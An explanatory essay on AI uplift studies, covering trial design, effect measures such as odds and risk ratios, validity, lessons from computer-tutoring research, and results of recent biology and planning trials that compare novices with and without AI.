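# Measuring AI capability by how much it helps novices carry out complex procedures

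## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers set two comparable groups the same task, give one group the AI and the other different resources (usually ordinary internet access), and compare the results. The participants are often novices and the task is often a long procedure, such as laboratory work, because a common worry is that AI will let untrained people do things that used to take years of training. AI companies, government institutes and universities have run such studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of them and discussed 16 studies. Six were about biology, and others were about software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than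 20 and the largest nearly 5,000.

Most tests of AI involve no such participants. In a benchmark, evaluators give the AI a fixed set of questions or tasks and grade its output, often with software. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide to tests of this kind from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The guide leaves out uplift studies because it treats them as a separate method. Uplift studies measure whether AI improves a user's ability to carry out tasks compared with a status quo such as internet search.

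Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to repeat. Large studies with people can take months to plan, run and analyse (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*), and newer models may appear in the meantime. The case for the slower method is that the result also depends on the person using the AI, who has to ask a useful question, notice errors in the reply and carry out the procedure.

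The way a novice and a model work together can raise or lower the results of an uplift study. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports a trial with GPT-4, argues that models often give better information when a person rewords requests and corrects mistakes. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), now the AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that language models are frequently wrong and might even make a novice less capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a large trial in a physical laboratory, concludes that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much the same models help with hands-on experiments.

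### Arms, novices and steps

A fair comparison needs groups that differ only in whether they have the AI. If participants chose their own group, the keener or more technically minded might pick the AI and do better for that reason alone. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random. Each group is called an arm of the trial, and the one without the AI under test is the control arm. The arms may still differ in skill, motivation and earlier experience with AI, but only by luck, and researchers can calculate how large a gap luck would plausibly produce. This design is called a randomised controlled trial, or RCT. In the OpenAI trial, which had 50 biology experts and 50 students, the researchers randomised each cohort separately, so that half of each had the internet alone and the other half had GPT-4 as well.

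A novice is a participant with little or no experience of the task, but each study sets its own threshold. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no hands-on experience of laboratory biology, though they may have known a fair amount of science. The students in OpenAI's study had each taken at least one university biology course, and turned out to be more educated and experienced than the researchers had expected. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial run by the research institute RAND, included participants from several tiers of skill. A finding about novices in one study may therefore not hold for those in another.

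A procedure is a sequence of actions in which later ones depend on earlier ones, and a step is any action in it that researchers can judge separately. The final outcome is whether a participant completed the whole procedure to the set standard. Step scoring records how far each participant got. When marking accuracy, OpenAI's graders gave a participant who missed a preliminary step no marks for the more advanced steps in the same section.

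### Three quantities

People easily confuse three things: what an AI can do alone, what a person can do with it, and what that person can do later without it. Knowing two of these is not enough to work out the third. Suppose people who have never baked try a ten-step sourdough recipe. An AI might answer nine in ten questions about the recipe correctly. With that AI on a phone beside them, perhaps 20 in 100 beginners would produce a loaf that a baker would accept. A month later, without the phone, perhaps 12 would.

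Uplift is the difference in success rate between beginners with the AI and beginners with only ordinary tools, such as a cookbook and a search engine. The 20 in 100 figure alone doesn't measure uplift, because some beginners would succeed without the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their uplift ratio divides the score of people with the AI by the score of people without it. Their synergy ratio divides the score of people with the AI by the higher of the scores for people alone and the AI alone.

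Suppose that on a written test people score 10 without help, the AI scores 30 and people with the AI score 20. The uplift ratio is 20/10 = 2, and the synergy ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67. The AI doubled people's score, but they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Real results vary. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial on computer-based biology tests, novices with AI often came close to the score of the AI alone or beat it. The AI-alone condition is harder to interpret for work done by hand, because a language model can describe the work but can't physically do it.

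Unlike uplift studies, human baselines compare people's scores with an AI's to see which is better. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) is about this comparison. An AI can outscore every human on a baseline test and still add little to what those humans achieve when they use it.

Measuring what people can do after they lose access to the AI requires a separate test, because someone can follow instructions to the end without learning much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these studies, gives the example of a two-hour session with AI followed immediately by a measurement, which cannot show whether any skill lasts once access ends. How much this matters depends on the study's purpose. A person who means harm can presumably keep using the AI throughout,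 but pupils have to sit exams without their tutor, so research on computer tutors is largely about unaided performance.

### What people mean by "uplift"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "uplift", which has been defined in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the definition in RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a guide to testing general-purpose AI, includes any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) defined the term more narrowly in 2024, when it said that its human uplift evaluations assess how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks, compared with existing tools. A trial on office work would meet only RAND's definition. AISI has run a randomised trial on ordinary work tasks, which it framed as a question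 of productivity gains.

The same set of standards describes OpenAI as rarely using the word "uplift", and as meaning by it a change in performance from one model version to the next. That would be a comparison between AIs, with no human user involved. This description is too sweeping. OpenAI's 2024 trial used "uplift" for the gap between people with GPT-4 and people with only the internet. The standards cite the system card for OpenAI's o1 model (the document on testing released with the model), but that card also refers to uplift "beyond existing resources". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions laboratory uplift studies too.

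Another objection is that "uplift" implies an improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or lower it. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer for this reason, but they keep the term because people in AI policy have settled on it. The alternative in the proposed standards is "treatment effect", the usual statistical term for the difference an intervention makes in either direction. It is more exact, but most of the published trials use "uplift".

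Here, uplift means the difference in performance on a task between people with access to an AI and people with other resources. It can be zero or negative, and the task need not be harmful.

### Putting a number on the difference

Suppose 200 beginners attempt the sourdough recipe, 100 in each arm. Ten people in the control arm and 20 in the AI arm bake an acceptable loaf. Statisticians call the share of people who have an outcome the "risk", even when the outcome is good, so the risks here are 0.10 and 0.20.

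The risk difference is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, or ten percentage points, which means one extra loaf for every ten people given the AI. The risk ratio is 0.20/0.10 = 2, so success is twice as common with the AI. The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. In the AI arm, 20 succeeded and 80 failed, so the odds are 20/80 = 0.25. In the control arm, the odds are 10/90, or about 0.111. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.111 = 2.25.

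These measures drift apart as success becomes more common. In each row below, the AI doubles the success rate.

| Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40 points | 2 | 6.00 |

Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio will overstate a benefit, sometimes badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.4 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points.

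Ratios also fail when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the calculation divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes some sense if the task really is impossible without AI. But the ratio is also infinite when the arms differ by only one success, such as none among 100 people in the control arm and one in the AI arm.

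Many studies record scores rather than success or failure. Researchers often report the results of these studies as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two arms' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose the bakers in the control arm complete an average of 3.6 of the ten steps, those in the AI arm complete 4.6, and the standard deviation is 3.5. Then d = (4.6 − 3.6)/3.5, or about 0.29. If the bakers' scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 2, the same one-step gain would have given d = 0.5. The effect size therefore depends on how much participants differ from one another as well as on how much the AI helped.

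The same modest improvement can produce a small rise in step scores and a proportionally much larger rise in successful loaves. If a loaf takes ten steps, each step succeeds 80% of the time independently of the others, and one failure ruins the bread, the chance of finishing is about 11%. Raising the success rate at each step to 85% nearly doubles that chance, to about 20%.

The first comparison to make is between everyone assigned to the AI arm and everyone assigned to the control arm, which measures the effect of being offered the AI. If only half of the AI arm ever opened it, the ten-point difference would mean a 20-point effect among those who did, provided that the offer alone changed nothing and nobody in the control arm used the AI. The difference is also uncertain because of chance. Its 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 in 100 such ranges from repeated trials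 would contain the true value, runs from about 0 to 20 points. Even with 200 bakers, the result is consistent with both a negligible benefit and a very large one.

### Four kinds of validity

Whether a figure like this supports a conclusion is a question of validity. The methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell divided validity into the four types described below. Paskov and colleagues draw on this division, as does *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate two of these types, internal and external validity, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

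Construct validity is how well a study measures what its authors intend it to measure. A quiz about bread, for example, is a poor measure of whether someone can bake it. Internal validity is the extent to which the AI, rather than something else, caused the difference between the groups. It would be in doubt if the bakers with the AI also had better ovens. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, places and tasks. A recipe that works in a test kitchen at sea level may fail in the mountains. Statistical conclusion validity is how well the data support a claim about an effect and its size. If one group baked two good loaves and the other baked one, the data would be too weak to support such a claim.

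Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. Researchers who ran a perfectly randomised trial with thousands of bakers would still learn little about baking if they scored only the quiz.

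## Answer-level and step-level help in tutoring research

Education researchers tested how computers could help novices decades before the first uplift study. They built computer tutors, programs that give students practice problems and comment on their work. Some tutors respond only to the final answer, and others respond to each step. Researchers have compared both kinds with human tutors and with no tutoring, usually by testing what students have learned. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed these experiments in *The relative effectiveness of human tutoring, intelligent tutoring systems and other tutoring systems*, sorting tutors by how much reasoning a student has to do between opportunities for help.

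### How a computer tutor works

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes a typical tutoring program as having two loops. The outer loop picks a task, such as a physics problem, and the inner loop runs once for each step the student takes. A step is an on-screen action that contributes to the solution, such as typing an equation or drawing an arrow for a force, so clicking "Save" doesn't count. Simpler programs have no inner loop. They collect the answer, mark it, and either let the student try again or move on. Researchers usually call these programs computer-aided instruction, and call programs with an inner loop intelligent tutoring systems.

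A tutor can comment on a step only if it can recognise a correct one. A teacher can enter every acceptable solution by hand, or programmers can write rules that the software uses to work out solutions. Andes, a tutor for introductory college physics, has more than 350 such rules (Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande, 2014, *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*). When a student types an equation, Andes turns it green if correct and red if not. The student can then click for a hint. Many tutors order their hints from general to specific, ending with a "bottom-out" hint that gives the exact step to enter.

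Tutoring systems are limited in what they can teach because they need to know the steps in advance. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) contrasts an essay on why the sky is blue with one on why the blues are popular. A tutoring system can check the first essay for the expected points about light, but it can correct only the writing in the second, because nobody can list the steps of a good argument beforehand.

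Many practical procedures have steps that experts can list. Steve, one of the systems in VanLehn's 2006 account, taught people to operate complex machinery such as a simulated naval diesel engine. Another, Sherlock, trained technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics. While a technician worked, Sherlock intervened only if a step would severely harm the equipment or the technician. Afterwards, it displayed the technician's steps beside an expert's. Help can therefore address individual steps even when it comes after the task is finished.

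### One problem with three kinds of tutor

VanLehn's 2006 paper includes a physics problem. A car starts from rest and accelerates steadily in a straight line, reaching 10 metres per second after 3 seconds. How far does it travel?

The solution uses three facts from physics. A car that starts from rest has an initial speed of 0. Under steady acceleration, its average speed is halfway between its initial and final speeds, or (0 + 10)/2 = 5 metres per second. The distance is the average speed multiplied by the time, or 5 × 3 = 15 metres. A student who mistakenly used the final speed instead of the average would get 10 × 3 = 30 metres.

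With an answer-based tutor, the student works on paper and types in only the final answer, such as "30 m". The program can mark this wrong and, if its author foresaw the mistake, add a hint about average speed. An unexpected answer such as 13 metres is harder to diagnose because it could come from bad physics or bad arithmetic. A student who reached the correct answer, 15 metres, by faulty reasoning would be marked correct.

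With a step-based tutor, the student also enters the working. The student might define *d* as the distance, *v* as the final speed and *t* as the time, and then type the equation *d* = *v* × *t*. The program marks the definitions correct and the equation wrong before the student has calculated anything. A first hint might point out that the car's speed changes during the trip, and the last hint would give the equation *d* = (*v*/2) × *t*. The student can see from the marking which line is wrong, but not which of the three pieces of physics in that line caused the error.

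A substep-based tutor can discuss the reasoning behind the line, usually in a typed conversation. It might ask for the car's starting speed, then its final speed, then its average speed. If the student correctly answers 0 and 10 but gives 10 again for the average, the tutor has located the mistake and can explain how to average a steadily changing speed. A human tutor can do the same and also follow up on anything else the student brings up.

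An answer-based tutor gives answer-level help. Step-based and substep-based tutors both give step-level help, the second in finer detail.

### Why a shorter chain of reasoning should help

VanLehn's lecture *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* presents the interaction granularity hypothesis, the intuitive idea that finer-grained help teaches more. VanLehn explains it by counting inferences, the small mental moves that lead from the problem to the answer. A student makes many inferences between interactions with an answer-based tutor, but only a few with a step-based tutor.

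The more inferences students make between checks, the harder it is for them to find their own mistakes. If a solution takes twelve inferences and the tutor marks only the answer, a student who gets it wrong has to look for the mistake among all twelve. If the tutor checks the work after every three inferences, the student has to search only the last three.

The distance to the next checkpoint also affects how useful a hint is, because a hint starts a line of reasoning that the student then has to finish. Suppose a student gets each further inference right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching a checkpoint two inferences away is 0.8², or 64%. If the next checkpoint is the final answer, eleven inferences away, the chance is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%.

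Researchers had suggested many reasons why human tutors might be so effective, including careful diagnosis of misconceptions and skill at motivating students. According to Ranganathan and colleagues, VanLehn counted nine explanations in the literature and judged only two viable. These were immediate feedback and prompting that pushes students a little further along a correct line of reasoning, both of which computer tutors can provide.

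### What VanLehn's review found

VanLehn's 2011 review compared different kinds of tutoring with each other and with no tutoring, which meant learning the same content without a tutor, such as by reading a textbook. For human tutoring, he included only studies of adults tutoring one student at a time.

The averages below, from his lecture, are effect sizes (*d*) for each type of tutoring compared with no tutoring. The last column shows how many individual results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large.

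| Type of tutoring | Average *d* | Number of results | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 | 66 |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 | 19 |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 | 14 |
| Human | 0.79 | 10 | 8 |

If test scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. An effect of 0.76 moves the same student to about the 78th, and an effect of 0.79 to about the 79th.

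VanLehn reports that researchers had widely believed the effects to be about 0.3 for answer-based tutors, 1.0 for intelligent tutoring systems and 2.0 for human tutors. The first estimate was about right, but the last was far too high. VanLehn concluded that the benefit of interaction rises from no tutoring to answer-based tutoring to step-based tutoring, then levels off. He called this pattern the interaction plateau.

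The table alone doesn't show a plateau, because the substep-based average is well below the step-based one. Experiments that directly compared the kinds of help provide better evidence for a plateau. In one series, students wrote short essays to answer questions such as whether the Earth pulls on the Sun. When an essay lacked a necessary point, some students discussed it by typing with a human tutor, and others with one of two conversational programs. A fourth group used a simple step-based tutor that displayed an explanation, which the researchers had adapted from one program's dialogue into plain text so that the content would match.

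LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a reference page from a learning-research centre, reports that the four groups' scores did not differ significantly in the first two experiments, and that all were about one standard deviation above those of students who had only read a textbook. Surprised, the researchers ran several more experiments and found one exception. When students who had never taken college physics used material written for students who had, they learned more from human tutors than from the displayed text. Novices may need a person to simplify explanations that are too advanced for them.

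Studies in other subjects found similar results. Medical students learning how the body controls blood pressure did about as well with short corrective texts as with a conversational program or expert human tutors. In a physics course, Frederick Reif and Lisa Scott gave 15 students human help with their homework and another 15 a step-based computer tutor, while 15 more did homework as usual. Compared with ordinary homework, the effect sizes were 1.31 for human help and 1.01 for the computer tutor, a difference that was not statistically significant.

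VanLehn argues in *What does the Interaction Plateau imply for Lifelong Learning Companions?* that the plateau occurs because teachers already place steps close enough together for most students to get from one to the next. A student who gets stuck therefore usually needs only a simple explanation, and has a reason to read it after just failing at the step.

Human tutors also use their freedom less than people tend to assume. According to VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, they seldom work out which misconception caused an error and usually just teach the correct idea again. Students rarely take the lead either. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students asked only about 3.3 substantial questions an hour, although they were preparing for an important course.

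### Bloom's "two sigma" claim

The belief that human tutoring has an effect size of 2.0 came largely from a 1984 article by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He summarised experiments in which tutored students scored about two standard deviations ("two sigma") above students in ordinary classes, and challenged researchers to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well. An improvement of that size would take a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th (Education Next, *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, 2024).

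VanLehn reexamined the two doctoral dissertations behind the article, and the blog Isegoria reprints his findings. Only one of the six experiments involved one-to-one tutoring, with an effect of 1.95. In the other five, each tutor taught three students at a time. The tutors were undergraduates studying education who had trained for a week, though people often supposed they were experts.

The tutored students also had to meet a higher standard. They and a second group, taught in a classroom, used mastery learning, in which students must pass a test on each unit before starting the next. The pass mark was 90% for the tutored students and 80% for the classroom group. Mastery learning in the classroom had an effect of about 1.0, half that of tutoring, and VanLehn argued that the higher pass mark could account for the difference.

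This is plausible but unproven, because these experiments never tested the higher pass mark and the tutor separately. It fits the researcher Albert Corbett's 2001 argument, cited by LearnLab, that computer tutors could also reach two sigma when they used mastery learning. Bloom's case is relevant to studies of AI help because a group with more help may also have done more practice or worked to a higher standard, and the resulting gains can be wrongly attributed to the help.

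### Can effect sizes from different studies be compared?

On average, step-based tutoring beats no tutoring by 0.76 and answer-based tutoring beats it by 0.31. These averages come from different experiments, with different students, subjects, tests and comparison groups, so the 0.45 difference between them may not reflect the true advantage of step-based over answer-based tutoring.

Some experiments in VanLehn's data compared two kinds of tutoring directly, so their average provides a check on the result of subtraction. The table shows both. A positive number favours the type named first.

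| Comparison | By subtraction | Direct average | Direct results | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-based and answer-based | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| Substep-based and answer-based | 0.09 | 0.32 | 6 | 2 |
| Human and answer-based | 0.48 | −0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Substep-based and step-based | −0.36 | 0.16 | 11 | 0 |
| Human and step-based | 0.03 | 0.21 | 10 | 3 |
| Human and substep-based | 0.39 | −0.12 | 5 | 0 |

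Subtraction gets the direction wrong in three of the six rows. For example, it makes substep-based tutoring look much worse than step-based tutoring, although the direct experiments slightly favour substep-based tutoring. In the first row, subtraction agrees well with the direct experiments, but that row contains only two direct results. The review's best-known lesson, that help with steps teaches more than help with answers, therefore depends heavily on comparisons between separate sets of studies.

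The flat part of the plateau has more direct evidence, though many of the experiments were small. Three of VanLehn's comparisons between Andes and a version with added dialogue had only 26, 21 and 12 students. With 13 students per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so a lack of significant differences in such studies doesn't show that two tutors are equally good. Human tutors outperformed step-based ones by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, so they may have a modest advantage.

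Apparent effects of tutoring can also come from differences in content. In Reif and Scott's experiment, the human tutors and the computer taught a problem-solving method that the students doing ordinary homework may never have seen. VanLehn also mentions two experiments in which students who only read a text the researchers had written for them learned as much as the tutored students. He suggests that the readers may have been less tired because they finished much sooner.

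In *The Interaction Plateau*, Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn compared answer-only help, step-based help and human tutoring in one experiment, which they believed nobody had done before. Twenty-one students worked on the same four physics problems for 45 minutes. One group used the full version of Andes, another used a version that responded only to answers, and the third had a human tutor.

On a multiple-choice test of concepts, the students who used the full version of Andes scored lowest. They had attempted fewer problems than the other groups, perhaps because they needed time to learn the program. Each group had about seven students, so the result is weak evidence about which kind of help is better in general. It does show that step-level help takes time to use, which can matter a lot in a short experiment.

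### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop and study tutors at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007) why more help with each step often isn't better. Giving students information saves them time and keeps them from getting stuck, but withholding it makes them recall, reason and notice errors for themselves, and this effort can be what produces the learning. Koedinger and Aleven called the problem of balancing the two the assistance dilemma.

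Some experiments support giving help early. Albert Corbett and John Anderson tested several versions of a tutor for computer programming. Students finished the exercises fastest with the version that made them fix each error immediately, and they did about as well on later tests as students whose tutor only flagged errors or waited to be asked for help.

In other experiments, students learned more when help came later. Santosh Mathan and Koedinger built two versions of a tutor for writing spreadsheet formulas. One corrected a wrong formula immediately. The other helped only after students had seen the spreadsheet produce wrong numbers and tried to find the cause. Students who used the second version did better on later tests. They had practised checking a result and tracing an error, which the first version did for them.

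The value of help depends on what the student already knows. A student with no idea how to begin may learn more from a worked solution than from another failed attempt, while one who is nearly competent learns less from being told the next step. Many human tutors therefore demonstrate a procedure first, then help while the student tries it, and gradually withdraw the help. According to VanLehn, inexperienced tutors sometimes prompt too much, which reduces both errors and learning.

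How the student responds to feedback also matters. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded ten students thinking aloud as they solved problems with Andes for two hours. After a red mark, students who asked for a hint tended to learn something new or remember something they knew. Those who kept trying without a hint tended not to learn anything or fix the mistake. However, some students click through to the last hint and copy it. The study was small and had no comparison group, so students who asked for hints may simply have been better at learning.

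Koedinger and Aleven called the dilemma a fundamental open problem and asked for research on how much help to give, to whom and when.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The same chatbot can give either kind of help, depending on how a person uses it. One beginner making sourdough might get answer-level help by asking for complete instructions and not returning to the chat until the loaf is in the oven. Another might get step-level help by describing the dough after every step and asking what to do next.

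Researchers in a tutoring experiment usually decide which kind of help each group can get, whereas participants given the AI in an uplift study usually decide for themselves how to use it. The result of an uplift study is therefore an average over participants with different habits. If those who asked for help at every step did better, this might be because more careful people ask more questions. People may also leave step-level help unused, as with the medical students who asked so few substantial questions.

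A chatbot can discuss far more subjects than a traditional tutoring system, because nobody has to enter the expected steps in advance. But Andes receives every equation as the student types it. A chatbot helping with a physical task usually depends on what the user reports or photographs, and a beginner is unlikely to mention a mistake they haven't noticed.

The largest difference is that tutoring studies usually score what students have learned, while most uplift studies score performance with the AI still present. A participant who copies a correct answer from a chatbot gets full marks, even though a student who copies a bottom-out hint, which gives the answer to a step, may learn nothing from it. Withholding help sometimes improves learning, but it would usually lower a participant's score in an uplift study. VanLehn's effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.76 are therefore not estimates of how much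 answers or step-by-step advice would improve a participant's performance.

The reasoning about long chains of steps may carry over better than the numbers, at least for work done by hand. A beginner who bakes from a chatbot's recipe still has to carry out all ten steps. If the bread comes out flat, any step could be the cause, and the recipe doesn't show which. Checking the dough along the way would narrow the search, much as a step-based tutor does for a student with a wrong equation. The tutoring experiments make that plausible, but they mostly tested it on problems students solved at a desk.

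## Trials that score answers and written plans

In the cheapest kind of uplift study, participants answer questions or write a plan at a desk, and graders mark the text. Researchers don't have to equip or supervise a laboratory, so they can test people on many tasks, but the cost is still considerable. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants earned $28 or $50 an hour, and the longest task could take 13 hours. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI paid the experts in its 2024 trial $100 an hour.

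A written answer can show that someone found the right information, chose between conflicting sources and ordered the steps sensibly, but not that they could do the work. Much of the skill in a long procedure is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words and people usually learn by doing or watching. A beginner with a chatbot might write an excellent sourdough recipe and still not recognise dough that has risen for too long. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its own trial, which tested access to information, not physical work.

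### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets. Four were multiple-choice, two required short written answers and two involved programming. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the AI arm could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could check one against another. People in the control arm could use the internet but not language models or the AI summaries above search results.

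Of the 57 participants, 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one arm, usually for a single programming task. The other ten, who had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all the questions in the other six sets. They switched between having the AI and only the internet from one task to the next, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without the AI.

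Novices' overall accuracy, after statistical adjustment, was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times as high.

The size of the benefit depends on the measure, as two of the sets show. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problem-solving, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with disease-causing organisms, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. The pathogen test had the larger gain in percentage points (31 against 23), but the virology test had the larger ratio (5.4 against 4.0).

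The marking rule probably enlarged both ratios. Each question lists several statements, and a participant has to pick out all the true ones and no others. Suppose a question has six statements and a novice judges each correctly 70% of the time, independently of the rest. The novice then has a 0.7⁶, or about 12%, chance of getting the whole question right. If AI raises accuracy on each statement to 80%, that chance rises to about 26%. The score more than doubles, although accuracy on each statement rises by only a seventh. The AI arm also did better on a more lenient measure, which counted how many choices a participant would have to change to reach the correct answer.

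### Comparisons with experts and with the AI alone

Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 41.3% against the experts' 31.0% on the pathogen test, and 27.7% against 22.2% on the virology test. The experts did better on a test of general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The experts also worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether expertise still helps when both groups have AI.

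On most of the sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices who had AI. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test against the novices' 25.3%, a synergy ratio of about 0.51. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, it scored 60.5% against the novices' 42.2%. Novices could have improved their scores considerably by copying the right model's answers.

The researchers suggest that participants relied on the models too little, because those who deferred to them more tended to score higher. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its output at least once. A novice who checks a technical answer without being able to judge it may replace a correct answer with a worse one. Participants also had to choose among models without knowing which was best for the question. On the pathogen test, they scored 41.3%, and the models alone averaged 41.1%.

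The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers took this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. The evidence is weak because the trial used only 18 of these questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early after a few participants found questions from it posted online.

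### Limits of the biology trial

AI gave no measurable advantage on the longest task, a programming-based exercise in virology. The AI arm averaged 53.4% and the control arm 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the main scientific paper behind the task, so there was less for an AI to find. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions given to people, so in one part of the task they marked people on seven criteria and the AI working alone on ten. The human and AI scores for that part are therefore not directly comparable.

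Participants knew whether they had AI, since nobody has devised a placebo chatbot, and this may have affected their expectations and effort. The available models also changed when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The researchers couldn't rule out that people in the control arm had secretly used AI elsewhere, but most of those doing the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

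Six of the eight sets also depended on the same ten people, so the hundreds of answers they gave are much weaker evidence about novices in general than about those ten. Some participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, which could have made them better than most beginners at getting useful help. Because the ten alternated between conditions, they could also have used something they learned from the AI to answer a later question without it, which would make the measured benefit too small.

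### The trials of 2024

Participants in two earlier studies produced longer written work, and neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. In OpenAI's trial of biology experts and students, each participant completed five research tasks, typically in 20 to 30 minutes each, and graders marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts with only the internet. The difference among students was 0.25 points. The larger difference among experts may not be due to their expertise, because they used a research-only version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests than the standard version the students used.

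Whether this was a null result depends partly on how many comparisons the researchers made. They compared the arms on several measures, for each task and each cohort. With 20 comparisons and no real effects, the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average, so researchers often set a stricter one. OpenAI did this, and none of the differences met the stricter threshold. It noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. OpenAI itself warned that in tests for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

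*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, tested teams instead of individuals. Twelve teams of three played attackers, and each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9.

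The plans written with AI averaged 3.30, and those written without it averaged 3.52. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 64% of such trials (p = 0.64). None of the plans scored in the range that the researchers called satisfactory. With only four teams in the control arm, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

These teams were not novices, as the suggested team was a strategist, someone with experience of biology and someone with experience of language models. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little background in biology or AI, whose plans ranked last and third from last among the 15 in the study. Both teams had a language model, and their low scores show that AI did not make up for their inexperience. The study can't show whether AI helped them, because it had no similar team without a model.

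### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run planning trials to inform its decisions about safeguards. It argues that a quiz score doesn't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, and that the proper comparison is with what people can already do using the internet.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, includes one of these trials. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 participants, recruited through two contracting firms, who spent up to two days writing a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others had Claude as well. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus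 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. In groups this small, though, one or two unusually able people can shift the average noticeably.

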